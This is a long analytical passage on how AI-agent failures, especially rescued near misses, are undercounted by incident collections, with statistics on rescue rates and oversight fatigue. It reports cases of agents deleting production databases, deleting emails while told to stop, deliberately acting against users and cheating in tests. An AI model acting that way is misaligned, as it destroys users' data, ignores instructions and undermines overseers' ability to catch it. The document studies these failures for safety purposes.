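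Feeling safer after a rescue is sometimes reasonable, because restoring a deleted folder shows that the backup works. But the incident is also evidence that the agent deletes folders it shouldn't. Suppose an agent has deleted the wrong folder twice in 200 runs and a colleague has restored it both times. The failure rate in those runs is 1%, which is probably worse than the team had assumed. The two successful rescues are only weak evidence that a third would succeed, because rescues that worked only half the time would still succeed twice in a row a quarter of the time. A team that remembers only that "it all worked out" might give the agent more access, when it should have reduced that access or at least tested its backups.

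Someone who regards an event as a success probably sees nothing to report. The diary entries about mistakes without consequences fit this guess, but Dillon and Tinsley didn't study reporting. Their experiments concerned luck, and a person who has spent a night on the phone to a hosting company may well not mistake that for a success. Near misses can also make people more cautious when they dwell on how close the disaster came. The comforting effect seems most likely for quick, easy rescues, which people also have the least reason to write down.

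### Heinrich's ratio and its critics

Because people report so few near misses, an analyst might try to estimate their number from recorded harms. The best-known ratio for doing this comes from Herbert William Heinrich, who worked for the American insurer Travelers and published *Industrial Accident Prevention* in 1931. He proposed that, of 330 similar accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and 1 causes a major injury. If the same ratio held for AI agents, five serious losses would imply about 1,500 harmless failures.

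Heinrich also concluded that if all 330 accidents have the same causes, a company can prevent the one major injury by studying and removing the causes of the 300 harmless events. Much near-miss reporting still relies on this idea. The idea doesn't depend on a fixed ratio, since near misses and serious accidents could share their causes even if the ratio between them varied.

The ratio varies. In 1969 Frank Bird, who worked for another American insurer, analysed about 1.75 million accidents from 297 companies. His ratio was 10 minor injuries, 30 accidents with property damage and 600 incidents with no visible injury or damage for every serious injury. *Opportunities to Enhance Barrier Management Through Incident Analysis* (Verschoor and Zitman, 2019) quotes van der Schaaf's estimate that near misses are about 10 to 100 times as common as accidents, which is close to the Institute of Medicine's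 range of 7 to 100. These figures don't all count the same things, but anyone who multiplied a number of harms by one of them would get answers that differ by a factor of ten or more depending on which one they chose.

There is no reason to expect the ratio to be constant. A fall from a roof is much more likely to kill than a fall on a wet floor, so a roofing firm and a supermarket will have different ratios. For AI agents, the ratio also depends on who can undo the damage. Once Railway began to hold deleted volumes for 48 hours, a ratio measured there the month before would no longer have applied.

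The bottom of Heinrich's triangle is also the hardest part to count. If the Dutch operators' answers were typical, official reports would miss about nine in ten errors that people made and corrected themselves, and any ratio based on such reports would be much too low. Critics, including the safety consultant Fred Manuele, have pointed out that Heinrich's original data are no longer available, so nobody can check how he arrived at the 300.

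The other objection is that minor and major events can have different causes. Before an explosion killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, the company had taken falling rates of personal injury as a sign that its refineries were safe. But most personal injuries come from things like slips and falls, and preventing those does little to stop a tower from overfilling with flammable liquid.

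Verschoor and Zitman defend the idea of common causes, arguing that studies in several industries have found that more near-miss reporting leads to fewer injuries, including more serious ones. They were working for a company that sells a reporting tool based on this idea, and the only study they cite for the claim is about construction sites. Even if the finding is right, it doesn't establish common causes. A company that starts to encourage near-miss reports may be improving its training and equipment at the same time, and injuries could fall for those reasons.

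Verschoor and Zitman also discuss an objection by the psychologist James Reason, who studied human error. Reason argued that near-miss reports are noisy and come too late because they mostly describe the last steps in a long chain of events. He preferred to audit the management decisions at the start of the chain. Verschoor and Zitman answer that near-miss reports should be combined with audits, which concedes that the reports aren't enough by themselves.

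Developers constantly correct coding agents that misunderstand a request, and a large collection of those corrections might show which instructions agents get wrong. It would probably not have revealed the overly powerful access token or the backups kept on the live volume in the PocketOS case, because those came from how PocketOS and Railway had set things up. But some rescued failures differ from disasters only in the outcome, like the Gemini agent's deletion of a branch that had a remote copy, and these are good evidence about the corresponding loss. Heinrich's idea is therefore safest to apply within a single type of failure, after checking the causes and measuring the ratio for that type.

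### What carries over to AI agents

Some of this very likely applies to agents. People who use them are busy, and fixing the agent's mistakes is part of the job. A developer who restores a deleted file during a coding session may see it as no different from the dozen other corrections they made. They would have the same reasons as the operators for not reporting it: the file is back, there are no consequences, and everyone already knows that agents sometimes do this.

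It is also often unclear where a report should go. The Dutch operators had one reporting system for the whole plant, and the nurses in Nanchong had one for both campuses. After an agent fails, the user could tell their employer, the company that made the agent (Cursor, in the PocketOS case), the company that trained the underlying model (Anthropic) or the company that hosts the data (Railway). More than a quarter of the nurses were unsure what a near miss was, even though their hospital had a reporting system. Users of agents have less guidance, because there is no agreed definition of an AI incident. This confusion probably suppresses reports, but nobody has measured by how much.

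Confidentiality could be a bigger obstacle than it was at the plant. A useful report about an agent may need to include the user's instructions, the commands the agent ran and the files it touched. These can contain client data, unreleased code or passwords. An employee may not be allowed to send them outside the company, and a company may not want its customers to know that an agent nearly deleted their records. Aviation has a confidential reporting scheme partly to overcome such worries, but people who rescue a client's files from an agent may have no comparable body they trust.

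The effect of embarrassment is harder to predict. The person who discovers the damage has often given the agent too much access or approved the command without reading it closely, as Grigorev did. Some workers may be using an agent without their employer's permission and would have to admit that to report a failure. The errors missing from the Dutch database were those that people had made and repaired themselves. If users think of an agent's mistake as their own, they may be just as unlikely to report it.

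But they may not think of it that way. An agent is easy to blame, and reporting its failure needn't get a colleague into trouble or spoil a working relationship, which was one of the nurses' main fears. Crane mostly blamed Cursor and Railway in the post, and several customers on Railway's forum quickly blamed an agent for losses it may not have caused. Users might therefore report agents' failures more readily than operators report their own, at least when the loss is large enough to be annoying. It is unknown whether they also do so for failures they fixed in two minutes, or whether a few easy rescues lead them to trust an agent with more.

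## What do AI incident collections record and miss?

Public lists of AI failures include some cases in which people repaired the damage. Four lists show how such collections handle rescued failures: the AI Incident Database, the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, the Agent Incident Registry, and a list from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. They draw on different sources and have different rules for what counts as one entry.

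The AI Incident Database accepts reports of any "alleged harm or near harm event" involving an AI system, whatever the type of AI. Contributors send in reports, mainly news articles, and editors group reports of the same incident under one number. When Mengesha and colleagues described the database in 2026, it held 1,460 incidents, and 123 named contributors had made 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions.

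The OECD monitor is much larger and mostly automated. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents (harm has occurred), hazards (harm could plausibly occur) and unrelated news. A near miss would normally be a hazard. Mengesha and colleagues found 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the monitor, but the second figure isn't a count of near misses, because hazards can also be dangers that have not yet led to any failure.

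*The Agent Incident Registry* covers only agents, including physical ones such as self-driving vehicles. Its compilers searched 17 kinds of source, including other incident databases, security advisories, company reports, court records and the press. They found 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates, leaving 487 records. According to the registry's web page, Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* (2026), each record is one event, but under the paper's rules a record can also be a campaign of attacks, a security advisory or an unexploited vulnerability. A near miss can qualify if a public source describes it.

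METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists cases in which an agent deliberately acted against its user's intentions. It can include near misses that caused no harm, but it excludes honest mistakes. By June 2026 the list had 44 incidents. METR took 18 from its own tests of models and 24 from public documents, nearly all of which were reports that Anthropic publishes with its new models. Companies shared the other two anonymously. METR doesn't treat the list as complete, even for its own tests. It found more than 100 cheating solutions in those tests and included only the most interesting.

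| Collection | Main sources | What qualifies | What one entry is | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | News articles and other reports from contributors | Alleged harm or near harm | An incident, sometimes a cluster of related ones | Yes |
| OECD monitor | News articles | Harm (incident) or plausible harm (hazard) | An event in the news | Usually as hazards |
| *The Agent Incident Registry* | 17 kinds of public source | A disclosed event or weakness involving an agent | An event, campaign, advisory or vulnerability | Yes |
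| METR | Its own tests, developers' reports, companies | An agent deliberately acting against its user's intentions | An incident | Only deliberate acts |

### The six filters

All four lists' definitions allow at least some near misses, so the definitions aren't the main obstacle to recording them. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters an event must pass before it appears in a public database: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture and scope. The invented example of the office worker, whose agent deleted a folder of client contracts that a colleague then restored from a laptop, shows which filters are likely to stop a rescued failure.

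Detection comes first. Mengesha and colleagues define it as harm that occurs and that someone could detect. Taken literally, this would exclude a near miss, because no harm occurs. A more generous reading requires only that somebody notice the failure. In the example, a colleague noticed it when trying to open a contract. If the worker had spotted the mistake and restored the folder before anyone needed it, only the worker would have known.

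Attribution means recognising the event as an AI failure. Someone who finds a folder missing may assume a coworker moved it, and once the folder is back, they have little reason to read the agent's history. People can also make the opposite mistake, like the customers on Railway's forum who blamed an agent for deleting data that was still there.

An event is recorded only if somebody writes it down and the record survives. The contracts folder case is lost at this stage, if not earlier, because nobody files a ticket. The operators at the Dutch chemical plant also did not write down most of the errors they had corrected.

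Even if the worker did file a ticket, it would have to reach someone willing to report the incident outside the company. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,901 incidents involving companies that file reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The companies had reported only 33 of these incidents, or 1.7%, in their filings. That figure is weak evidence of how often companies disclose small office mishaps, since the filings are meant to cover risks that matter to investors. But the companies left out most of the incidents even though journalists and others had already made them public. Only people inside the company know about the contracts folder, so its disclosure depends entirely on them.

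Capture is the step at which a collection finds the report. Most contributors to the AI Incident Database submit articles they happen to come across, though some also search for them. The OECD monitor draws only on news outlets. Both would probably miss a post about the folder on a little-read blog, but the registry's compilers search more widely and might find it.

Finally, each collection accepts only cases within its scope. The AI Incident Database could accept the deletion as a near harm. The OECD's models might classify it as a hazard, or as an incident if they counted half an hour without the contracts as harm. METR would reject it because the agent picked the wrong folder by mistake.

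Mengesha and colleagues note that the biases at these stages multiply. Modest differences at each filter can therefore produce a large gap between the recording formula's a, the chance that an unrescued failure passes all six filters, and b, the same chance for a rescued failure. If a rescue halved the chance of passing each of the first four filters, b would be a sixteenth of a. With the 95% rescue rate from the earlier invented example, the count of failures would then be too low by a factor of about nine, on top of any ordinary under-recording.

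PocketOS passed all six filters easily because Crane publicised the deletion himself. Near misses occasionally pass too. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reviews the 109 incidents that the AI Incident Database added between February and April 2026. In one, an apparently AI-generated sepsis alert prompted staff to give a dialysis patient potentially dangerous fluids, and a clinician intervened. But Atherton classed seven of the 109 as failures of agents or similar workflow software, and in all seven the software's action took effect. Four deleted data, including those at PocketOS and DataTalks.Club, one caused an outage, one published a blog post attacking a volunteer programmer, and one completed a task that a project had set aside for a newcomer to learn from. Losses that are later recovered therefore seem to reach the database more easily than near misses, probably because an outage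 gives people something to report before the rescue.

### Counts of failures

The registry offers a rough check on how many near misses get recorded, because its compilers coded how each event became public separately from whether anyone suffered a real consequence.

| How the event became public | Records | With realised harm | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 | 18 |
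| Safety failure | 92 | 87 | 5 |
| Responsible disclosure of a weakness | 199 | 2 | 197 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 | 83 |
| Total | 487 | 184 | 303 |

A *safety failure* is an event that no attacker triggered, such as an agent running a destructive command by mistake. Of the 92 safety failures, 87 did harm and 5 did not. Forty-four of the 92 involve physical systems without generative AI, which have little to do with office software, and 43 of those did harm. The pattern is similar in the 38 cases in which a generative AI agent acted, of which 34 did harm and 4 did not.

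Agents' accidents are unlikely to do harm nearly every time. Even at the lowest ratio from medicine, 7 near misses for each adverse event, 87 harmful failures would come with about 600 near misses. The rest of the table suggests that the registry has only five because people have little reason to publish an accident that a colleague has already put right. The registry has many harmless cases that somebody did have a reason to publish. Security researchers look for weaknesses and announce them as part of their job, and 280 of the 285 disclosures and demonstrations did no harm. A single independent research site supplied 75 of the 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted, and none of the 75 involved realised harm.

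The registry can't show how many near misses are missing, however. The ratio of harmless to harmful failures in a list depends on two unknowns:

5 ÷ 87 = (near misses ÷ harmful failures) × (recording share of near misses ÷ recording share of harmful failures)

If the registry were equally likely to record near misses and harmful failures, there would be about 0.06 near misses for every harmful failure. If it were 50 times as likely to record a harmful failure, there would be about 3, and if it were 1,000 times as likely, about 57. The registry's figures are compatible with all three ratios. The number of duplicates the compilers found doesn't help either because, as the paper points out, repeated reports of some events can't be used to estimate how many others nobody disclosed.

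The share without harm, 5 out of 92, isn't a rescue rate either. The compilers coded harm as realised whenever a real party suffered a consequence, even if somebody later reversed it, so the other 87 include recovered losses. Some of the five may have been harmless through luck. The registry has a field for reversibility, but the sources give too little information to make it usable. For 390 of the 487 records, they don't show whether a safeguard worked.

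The paper rules out using the registry to estimate failure rates, rank vendors or judge how well safeguards work. It also acknowledges a conflict of interest, since the authors work for a company that sells agent-security products and decided what to collect and how to code it. A second person checked every record but could see the first person's labels, so the check doesn't show whether two people working independently would agree. A security company has an interest in making attacks look common, but less apparent reason to leave out accidents that did no harm, so the shortage of near misses probably has more to do with the sources.

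A search of social media found many more small failures. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) started with about 3.4 million posts on X from October 2025 to March 2026 that mentioned AI and had a screenshot or a link to a chat. The study looked for *scheming*, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its users don't share, and for related behaviour such as ignoring a direct instruction. One language model discarded most of the posts, and another scored the remaining 183,420 from 0 to 9 for strength of evidence. Removing duplicates from the 895 posts that scored at least 5 left 698 incidents. In one, an agent deleted or archived hundreds of emails while its user repeatedly told it to stop.

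Most of the harms were limited, minor or easy to recover from. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that the AI Incident Database had recorded only a small fraction of these incidents. Their search found about 140 incidents a month, compared with the two or three agent and workflow failures a month in Atherton's review. The categories differ, since some of the 698 incidents involved only a chatbot's false statements, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Evidently, people also post screenshots of failures that no newspaper would cover.

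They also conclude that the true rate is almost certainly higher than their data suggest, because many users don't report odd behaviour, developers may have to keep their work confidential, and less technical users may not recognise odd behaviour when it happens. They add that nobody can say how much higher the rate is without access to AI developers' internal monitoring.

Some of the 698 incidents may not belong in the collection. Screenshots can be fake, users can exaggerate, and 516 of the incidents scored exactly 5, a level that allows for partial evidence or minor behaviour. This is less of a problem for counting failures than for counting scheming, because an agent that deletes the wrong files through confusion has still failed. The researchers also told the scoring model to treat doubtful cases as ordinary errors and score them lower, so their method would have excluded many accidents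 like the deleted contracts folder.

METR warns that there may have been much more severe incidents that companies didn't report or didn't catch. All of this evidence suggests that public collections undercount failures, especially near misses, but it doesn't establish by how much.

### Counts of harms

Collections miss harms too, but they can count the same harm several times. Mengesha and colleagues looked for cases in the United States in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The OECD monitor appeared to have 77 matching incidents for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general stories. For 2024, the count fell from eight to one.

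This is partly because the monitor adds articles to an event for only four days. An article about a lawsuit or an investigation may appear months later, and the OECD acknowledges that the monitor is likely to treat it as a separate event. A deletion that journalists kept covering could also be recorded as several events.

Composite entries, which describe a pattern rather than a single event, can also distort totals. The AI Incident Database had 12 matches for 2025, and a language model estimated that they involved between 10,014 and 110,025 harms in total. Nearly all of these came from two composite entries. One was based on OpenAI's statement about how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other on an assessment of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harm. The 2024 total was two, so simply adding up the estimates would make it look as if the problem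 had grown at least 5,000-fold in a year.

These errors are probably worst for subjects like teenage suicide, which attract lawsuits and heavy coverage. Duplicates don't explain most of the OECD monitor's size. Allmendinger and colleagues merged it with the AI Incident Database and a third collection, checking each of the monitor's reports for actual harm and combining records of the same event. This left 9,001 incidents since 2016, of which 6,129 came only from the OECD monitor.

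Press attention can both raise and lower the totals. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD paper, sorts the monitor's news reports into 14 themes and finds that some take up a growing share of coverage while others decline or come and go. A theme's share can therefore fall just because journalists have become more interested in something else.

In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) reason that as AI attracts more attention, people report more incidents even if the systems are no more dangerous. But as AI becomes routine, each incident seems less newsworthy and more go unreported. They suspect that this growing under-reporting "heavily dominates", but they don't estimate its size. Their report argues that insurers should cover AI agents, and its lead author works for a company in that business, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting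 Company.

The size matters for one of their own results. Between 2023 and 2025, incidents involving generative or other frontier AI in the AI Incident Database roughly doubled, while businesses' spending on access to AI models grew 25-fold. Incidents per dollar fell to 8.7% of their 2023 level. AI may have become much safer to use, but if the share of incidents that reached the database had also fallen to 8.7% of its 2023 level, the true number per dollar wouldn't have changed. A fall of that size in two years seems unlikely, but a smaller one would still account for part of the apparent improvement, and better rescues could account for some of it too.

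Trout and colleagues also combined the AI Incident Database with lawsuits and with figures from OpenAI and Anthropic on banned accounts and harmful content. Their combined measure of incidents grew about 3.8-fold over the two years, while their measure of use grew about 19-fold. The ratio of incidents to use still fell, to 31% of its 2023 level, when they left out the database, so the result doesn't depend on that source alone. But the companies' figures include prevented harm as well as actual harm, and they rise when a company gets better at detecting abuse. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't separate near misses from actual harms, and that nobody knows how often AI fails inside businesses, which have reputations to protect.

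Mengesha and colleagues argue that even a database with some double counting is probably a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm, because so many harms go unreported. That seems right for the total, but the assumption is less safe for a narrow, heavily publicized subject, where 77 entries may turn out to be three cases. It's also unsafe to treat a trend in the number of entries as a trend in harm without checking how the sources have changed.

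### The severity of individual entries

Incident collections may describe a recovered loss as permanent. According to the OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data*, Grigorev "lost 2.5 years of data" when Claude Code deleted the DataTalks.Club database, but AWS had returned the data about a day later. The entry still contained the error on 23 November 2026, almost nine months afterwards. It mentioned "subsequent mitigation steps" but not the recovery. The OECD's PocketOS entry also omitted the recovery and still listed "significant data loss" on 20 November, nearly seven months after the data was restored.

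Timing probably explains the mistake in the PocketOS case. When an event is added to the monitor, a language model writes its summary from three of the articles about it. The first articles about PocketOS appeared before the recovery. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026) described the "irretrievable destruction" of the database, which was a fair reading of Crane's post at the time. Railway restored the data the day after that post, so news of the recovery could easily have fallen within the monitor's four-day window. But under the method the OECD describes, the monitor can add new articles to an event without rewriting its summary.

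Timing is a poor explanation for the DataTalks.Club entry, because Grigorev already had his data back when he told the story in his newsletter, alexeyondata, and he mentioned the recovery before the timeline of the incident. The press may have emphasised the recovery less. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* also included the claim that 2.5 years of records "were nuked in an instant", with "a happy ending of sorts" in the line below. A model summarising several such articles could easily keep the deletion and omit the recovery.

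The AI Incident Database, where people edit the entries, covers both cases better. Its description of the PocketOS incident includes Railway's help in recovering the data. Its DataTalks.Club description says the 2.5 years of data were jeopardised rather than lost, and adds that AWS reportedly restored a snapshot. It isn't clear whether the editors wrote these descriptions after the recoveries or corrected earlier versions. However, both entries' titles mention only the deletions, so a researcher working from a list of titles would miss the rescues.

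Careful human coding doesn't always prevent the problem. *The Agent Incident Registry* opens with the Replit deletion and says it "caused real data loss". Lemkin had recovered the data with a rollback in July 2025, more than a year before the compilers closed the registry's first edition in September 2026. The phrase is defensible, because the data were gone until the rollback and the paper was contrasting an actual event with a weakness researchers had only demonstrated. But a reader who didn't know the case would naturally assume the loss was permanent.

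These events still belong in a count of harms. An outage that leaves rental companies without their bookings is harmful even if the bookings come back, so the OECD's models were right to class it as an incident. But the OECD's summaries are wrong about how much of the harm lasted. Someone who used them to count permanent data losses would include both PocketOS and DataTalks.Club, although apparently neither loss was permanent. Nobody has checked a large sample of entries for this mistake, so we don't know how common it is. These three cases are unusually well documented, and entries on obscure cases may be harder to correct if whoever recovered the data never published an update.

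METR avoids the problem by not scoring harm. It rates how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task and what it did to hide this. Both ratings depend on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. A rescue therefore doesn't change how serious the agent's behaviour looks, whether or not the rescue was reported. But the scores don't show how much anyone lost.

To describe losses, a collection needs to record the initial damage, what people recovered and how long that took. Changing the PocketOS entry to "no data lost" would correct an error, but the entry would then understate the loss if it left out the weekend that Crane and the rental companies spent rebuilding bookings by hand.

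## If people usually catch the failure, why count it?

A business that uses AI agents may not care how many near misses a database leaves out. A lost contract hurts its clients unless a colleague quickly restores it. On this view, an agent and the people around it form one system, and users should judge that system by the harm that remains after rescue. Newspaper readers likewise judge a paper by the errors left after editing. Counting every corrected slip could also exaggerate the danger, given how often the users in *SWE-chat* pushed back.

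Some safety researchers would agree with much of this. *From Safety-I to Safety-II* (Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite, 2015) criticises hospitals for studying safety almost entirely through accidents. When something fails once in 10,000 times, managers seldom ask why it went right the other 9,999. Hollnagel and colleagues credit the staff, who keep adjusting their work to conditions that no procedure fully anticipates. They call the usual approach Safety-I, which tries to minimise failures and treats people mainly as a source of error, and contrast it with Safety-II, which tries to make as many things as possible go right and holds that people "are the adaptive solution". They also consider it meaningless to classify the parts of such a system as working or failing, which would rule out a separate failure rate for the agent.

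This describes some work with agents well. A developer who lets an agent try something, sees it go wrong and rolls it back may work just as safely as one who checks every step, and faster.

But Hollnagel and colleagues want to combine the two approaches, which means still studying failures. They would also want to know how a coworker came to have the missing contracts on a laptop, and whether that would happen again. A register of lasting harms can't show either.

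Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, rejects Safety-II. *Safety-III* (Leveson, 2026) argues that when no losses have occurred, people often think risk has fallen, even though only their perception of it has changed. They may then become overconfident and take more risk. Leveson would instead control hazards, which are system states that can lead to a loss. Giving patients the wrong drug is a hazard even if most of them come to no harm, and studying only the unharmed patients won't prevent the error.

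Leveson's argument also supports part of the objection. She distinguishes reliability from safety with the example of a gun, which fires as reliably in an empty desert as in a crowded mall but is less safe in the mall. An agent's failure rate is closer to a measure of reliability. An agent that spoils a disposable test folder in one run out of ten may be much safer than one that wipes a live database in one run out of 10,000. Publishing the failure rate as an index of danger would therefore be a mistake unless the failures are graded by the harm they could have caused.

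### A small fall in the rescue rate

If people rescue most failures, the remaining harm depends heavily on how consistently they do it. With n runs, a failure rate of f and a rescue rate of r, the number of unrescued failures is n × f × (1 − r). If the rescue rate falls from 95% to 90%, the unrescued share rises from 5% to 10%, so unrescued harm doubles even though the number of runs and the agent's failure rate stay the same.

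The effect of a five-point fall depends on where it starts. In general, a fall of d multiplies the number of unrescued failures by 1 + d ÷ (1 − r), where r is the rescue rate before the fall. For an agent with 2,000 failures:

| Rescue rate | Unrescued before | Unrescued after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 45% | 1,000 | 1,100 | 10% |
| 80% to 75% | 400 | 500 | 25% |
| 95% to 90% | 100 | 200 | 100% |
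| 99% to 94% | 20 | 120 | 500% |

A small drop in the rescue rate matters most when people catch nearly every failure, which is also when the objection is most convincing. Suppose one agent fails 2,000 times in a million runs and people rescue 99% of the failures, while another fails 40 times in a million and people rescue half. Both leave 20 unrescued failures, so a customer who looked only at harm would see no difference. If the rescue rate fell by five percentage points for each, the first agent would leave 120 unrescued failures and the second would leave 22.

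The harm rate can also stay flat while people get worse at catching failures. If an improved agent fails half as often but the rescue rate falls from 95% to 90%, the harm rate doesn't change. Managers might not realise that their staff now miss twice as large a share of the failures.

This arithmetic treats all failures as equally serious. A fall in the rescue rate will do less damage than the table suggests if people stop fixing trivial failures first, but it could do more if they begin to miss the failures that are hardest to notice or undo.

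### Complications and deaths in surgery

Hospitals measure a version of the same problem. Surgeons can't prevent every complication, but staff can often save a patient who develops one. Researchers call a death after a complication a *failure to rescue*. According to *Post-Operative Care of the Cancer Patient*, Silber and colleagues introduced the measure in 1992 after reviewing about 6,000 gallbladder and prostate operations. They linked failure to rescue to characteristics of the hospital rather than of the patient.

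Ghaferi, Birkmeyer and Dimick (2009) tested whether complications or rescue explained why some American hospitals lost more surgical patients than others. They studied 84,730 patients who had general or vascular surgery between 2005 and 2007, ranked the hospitals by risk-adjusted mortality and divided them into five groups. The groups with the lowest and highest mortality compare as follows:

| | Lowest mortality | Highest mortality |
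|---|---|---|
| Deaths among all patients | 3.5% | 6.9% |
| Patients with any complication | 26.9% | 24.6% |
| Patients with a major complication | 16.2% | 18.2% |
| Deaths among patients with a major complication | 12.5% | 21.4% |

Complications were about as common in both groups of hospitals, but patients who had a major one were much more likely to die in the worst hospitals. Ghaferi and colleagues separated the two rates because they need different remedies. Payers and regulators were focusing on preventing complications, which could have left most of the difference in mortality unchanged.

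Multiplying the last two rows roughly shows this. In the highest-mortality group, about 3.9% of all patients died after a major complication. Matching the best group's complication rate would have lowered that to about 3.5%, and matching its rescue rate would have lowered it to about 2.3%. AHRQ PSNet's *Variation in hospital mortality associated with inpatient surgery* notes that earlier research linked better surgical outcomes to nurse staffing and specialists in intensive care.

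Hospitals still differ in how often patients die after serious complications. Schwappach, Zwahlen and Havranek (2026), in *Between-Hospital Variation in Failure to Rescue After Major Surgery*, examined 41,506 Swiss patients who developed such complications between 2019 and 2023, of whom 17.6% died. Among the 61 hospitals with enough cases to compare, the adjusted odds of death were 3.1 times as high at the worst hospital as at the best. But only about 3.4% of the variation came from differences between hospitals, and most came from the patients or from other things the study didn't measure.

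Schwappach and colleagues also point out that hospitals that look harder for complications may find more of them, including milder ones, which raises their complication rates and lowers their failure-to-rescue rates. A company that starts logging every small mistake by its agents could likewise appear to have worse agents and better rescuers when neither has changed.

The response to complications can also get worse without a rise in total deaths. *Impact of Residents' Mass Resignation in Cardiovascular Surgery* examines a surgical service after its trainee doctors left. Thirty-day mortality did not increase, but after adjustment for other factors, their absence predicted both serious complications and failure to rescue. The evidence is fairly weak, because a simple comparison by quarter showed no significant difference in either.

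Complication and rescue rates can be more closely related than they were for Ghaferi and colleagues. *Volume-Outcome Relationship in Surgical and Cardiac Transcatheter Interventions* describes a study of almost 120,000 Medicare patients in which hospitals that did few operations were worse at rescue and, for two of the three types of operation, also had more complications. Similarly, an office with poor backups might also give its agents careless instructions, so that f is high and r is low for the same reason.

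### What could weaken rescue

The simplest way for human rescue to break down is for each reviewer to get more runs. Suppose an agent does 100 runs a day, which is all a reviewer has time to check, and the reviewer catches 95% of the failures. Over a period with 100 failures, five get through. If the company doubles the number of runs without giving the reviewer more time, there are 200 failures, the reviewer still catches 95, and 105 get through, 21 times as many as before. This is an extreme case, because somebody may notice an unchecked failure later, but it shows that people don't automatically catch more failures as use grows.

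*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this *oversight saturation*. Agents produce more than people can review, and reviewers tire, trust the output too readily or approve requests by reflex. The best measurement of approval by reflex comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company had 1,053 paid testers work with its coding agent, which asked permission before taking actions. Once in each session, the company replaced the text of an ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

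Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing manual approval with an automatic check. The testers also worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, and people may be more careful with a live database. Someone who approves a bad command can still notice the damage and repair it, so the 13.6% isn't a rescue rate. But the decline during a session is hard to dismiss, and it suggests that a short trial would overstate how well people supervise an agent all day.

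People can also check diligently and still miss the failure. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw a coding agent whose work contained silent defects. They ran tests and inspected the output, but didn't produce the evidence that would have exposed the defects. They were about equally confident on every task, though they found many more defects on some tasks than on others. The amount of checking needed can differ between agents that fail about equally often. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

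When an agent acts fast enough, no one can intervene. No one at PocketOS could have read and stopped a command that finished in nine seconds, so the rescue depended entirely on repair, which is possible only when the action is reversible. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used the company's own model to classify 998,481 agent actions and judged only 0.8% of them, such as sending an email to a customer, to be irreversible. That is reassuring about typical actions, but a run can contain many actions, and each one was classified in isolation.

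Several failures at once can overwhelm rescuers who cope well with one at a time. Waymo's driverless cars occasionally ask remote staff to confirm what to do at traffic lights that have lost power. During a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in a day, but so many asked for help at once that requests backed up. Waymo acknowledged in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that the delays added to congestion. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, at least three of the cars obstructed emergency services, and one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the fault lay with operational management rather than the cars' software. An average rescue rate from ordinary days would have been a poor guide to how quickly staff could respond that weekend.

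Agents may also make a problem harder to fix before anyone sees it. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) expects companies to let agents respond first when their software breaks. He fears an incident in which the agents try to repair a fault, make it worse, and leave people to untangle both the original fault and the attempted repairs. This is a prediction, and he does not estimate how often it would happen.

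Evidence from ordinary use is more encouraging. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 57% of surveyed developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. Anthropic found that experienced users of Claude Code let it run without approvals in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for newer users. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for newer users. They may be moving from checking every step to watching for problems.

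Interruptions are a poor substitute for a rescue rate, though. People often interrupted because Claude was slow or they wanted to do the next step themselves. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December while the agent became more successful at their hardest tasks. Staff may have caught the same share of fewer failures, or they may have started to miss more. Finding out which happened requires a count of failures. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) says that much of the empirical research on oversight uses artificial checking tasks, so evidence from real work is scarce.

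### Do people keep the skill to rescue?

People who rarely do a task without AI may get worse at it, and so become less able to notice or fix an AI system's mistakes. The best-known evidence is from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced an AI tool for spotting these growths, then used it on some days and not on others. It compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the tool arrived with 648 unaided ones from the three months after.

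The same 19 doctors did both sets. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. The difference of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) persisted after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

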